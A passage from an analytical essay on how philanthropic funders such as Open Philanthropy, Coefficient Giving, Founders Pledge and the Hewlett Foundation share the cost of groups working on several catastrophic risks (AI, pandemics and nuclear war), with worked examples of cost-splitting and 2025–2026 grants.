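None of the three funds would pay the group's full $2 million cost alone, because each would need at least 50 units of benefit to justify it and none gets that much. Together they get 60 units, which is enough. If they split the cost in proportion to their benefits, each gets 30 units per $1 million. If they each paid $667,000 instead, the nuclear fund would refuse, because it would get only 7.5 units per $1 million.

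The nuclear fund might refuse anyway, because the AI and pandemic funds would be willing to pay $2.2 million between them and it could get its five units without giving anything. If the pandemic fund gave nothing, the other two would offer at most $1.4 million and the group would have to shrink or close.

The funds also have to agree on how much each one benefits. If the AI fund knew only that AI accounted for 35 to 90 per cent of the 60 units, as in Open Philanthropy's middle band, its benefit could be anywhere from 21 to 54 units. It would offer at most $840,000 for 21 units, but for 54 it should pay the full $2 million itself.

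This assumes that the group's staff are as effective as specialists would be. If working on several risks cut their output by more than about 17 per cent, the group would no longer be worth $2 million, however the funds split the cost. A 20 per cent cut, for example, would reduce the total to 48 units. Shared offices and contacts could make up for some of the loss, but a funder should ask for evidence of that.

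A donor with a single budget only has to compare 60 units with 50, and doesn't need to divide the benefits. Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity funds get most of their money from the same couple, so the division between them is partly bookkeeping. If a group looks worth its total cost, Coefficient shouldn't turn it down just because Coefficient's teams can't agree on the shares.

### Ways to share the cost

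General support is the simplest remedy. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to CLTR and Global Shield under both AI and biosecurity, and let CLTR decide how to divide its money. General support lets a group move staff to whichever risk offers the best opportunity, which is a major reason to fund a broad group.

Backing a group that works on several risks requires trust. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) describes a $2.5 million gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy counted the gift as work on AI risk. Matheny divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for studies of emerging technology and security. Some of this work may reduce AI risk only indirectly.

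A funder that wants more control can split its grant by subject. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute both general grants and separate grants for its AI governance work. Such grants are easier to assign to a budget, but each fund may pay only for its own programme and leave the director's salary and the rent to someone else. Zvi criticises a similar habit in donors who always want to be the funder of last resort, because they reward organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk and punish those that protect it. A split grant would be fairer if it included a share of the running costs.

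A cross-risk budget avoids the division. *Future of Life Institute*, published by Open Philanthropy, lists four general support grants from 2017 to 2020, worth $626,000 in total, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Coefficient Giving now has a fund for work outside its AI and biosecurity funds. The fund had made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million by March 2026, according to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki. That total doesn't measure support for multi-risk groups, because the fund can also pay for work on a single neglected risk. A general fund may lead AI and biosecurity specialists to stop considering broad groups because they assume its staff will.

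Smaller donors can support work on several risks through a pooled fund. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* accepts donations from anyone and makes grants to reduce risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and conflict between great powers. In its *2025 Impact Report*, Founders Pledge calls this an "all-hazards approach" and says it catches opportunities that narrower funds miss. At least four of the fund's ten grants that year, worth $700,000 of about $1.68 million, covered more than one risk area. One paid for American and Chinese experts to discuss AI and biosecurity, and another funded training on advanced AI for arms control negotiators.

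Donors to a pooled fund give up control over how it divides their money between risks and when it spends it. The Founders Pledge fund received $8.25 million in 2025 but granted about a fifth of that amount, and had $7.46 million left in early December. Founders Pledge said much of the money had arrived late in the year and that it would spend most of it over the following quarters. In the first half of 2026 it directed over $1 million to frontier AI. A donor who wanted more nuclear work would have had to wait, though the fund paid for talks on AI and nuclear weapons in October.

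Funders can also pool money to work on a single risk. Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, the foundation PAX sapiens and Carnegie Corporation of New York formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers because many nuclear projects cost more than one funder could provide. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and funded 12 projects with $5.44 million. Carnegie reports that the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has since joined. A consortium like this can fund projects that are too large for one donor, but it doesn't solve the problem of groups that belong to no single cause.

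### Hewlett's 2026 grants

The Hewlett Foundation, which left nuclear security after 2014, returned to technology risks with a programme that spans AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The programme began with $10 million in exploratory grants (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The foundation's president, Amber Miller, writes in RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (2026) that government moves too slowly and industry too fast for either to manage these technologies alone.

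Half of the money went to two universities. The Hoover Institution at Stanford got $2.5 million to start a Tech Futures Lab, which will use war games and other exercises to look for strategic surprises from AI, bioengineering, quantum technology and other fields. This research has to cover many fields because nobody knows which one the next surprise will come from.

Vanderbilt University got the same amount over two years for a much narrower project. Its researchers are studying information warfare that uses AI, according to the university's *Project Sift* (2026).

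The remaining $5 million went to at least 11 other organisations, an average of at most about $450,000 each. Some, such as RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, work on many subjects. Others specialise, including the AI Now Institute and the pandemic funder Sentinel Bio. Hewlett's programme covers more subjects than many of its grantees do. It didn't need to find groups that understood all three technologies, and it could rely on specialists for expertise it lacked.

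In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a further $100 million through 2031 and another $10 million in exploratory grants for the rest of 2026. It will fund work on protecting infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, on weaknesses that new technologies create, and on rules for governing those technologies. Eli Sugarman is leading the programme while it starts up. He also runs Special Projects, a budget the foundation has used for joint grants and new areas of work, so his team can make a grant without first deciding which technology it belongs to.

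Much of this money will probably go to problems short of a global catastrophe, such as deepfakes and attacks on water systems. It is also too early to know whether the exploratory grants worked. The two large ones paid mainly for research, which suits a funder still deciding what to support.

### Does breadth suit research or advocacy?

Working on several risks probably suits groups that advocate to officials better than it suits most research groups, because contacts carry over from one risk to another more easily than expertise does. An adviser who has earned a minister's trust on pandemics can ask for a meeting about AI and bring an AI specialist along. By contrast, a virologist would need years of new training to evaluate an AI model.

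The history of these groups fits this view. CLTR and Global Shield both won large grants that counted towards AI and biosecurity. GCRI, which mainly did research, shrank to one person, while RAND covers several risks through separate centres. An early review by Open Philanthropy named seven organisations that worked on catastrophic risks in general. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had a budget of only about $1.1 million a year. The former closed in 2024, and the latter now campaigns on AI alone.

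That evidence is weak, though. Large grants show what funders believed rather than what the groups achieved. Baum blames GCRI's decline partly on funders and colleagues who preferred work on specific risks, but he also takes full responsibility and says the institute could have done much differently. Single-risk groups close too, as the Center for AI Policy did.

It is usually better for a specialist group to run a public campaign, because the campaign needs a simple message and may make enemies. Unofficial diplomacy is more like briefing and can benefit from breadth, because the same Chinese and American experts can discuss both nuclear weapons and AI. More than half of the Founders Pledge fund's 2025 grant money went to unofficial talks of this kind, several of which covered more than one risk.

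Some research also requires a group that covers several risks. A foundation that divides its money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs to compare them, and specialists on one risk are poorly placed to do that. For a single question that involves two risks, a joint project between specialists may be enough, and it can end when they have the answer.

Before giving general support to a broad policy group, a funder could ask the group for the names of officials who have used its advice on more than one risk, and call a few of them. If the group can't name any, the funder may do better to fund only the group's strongest programme.
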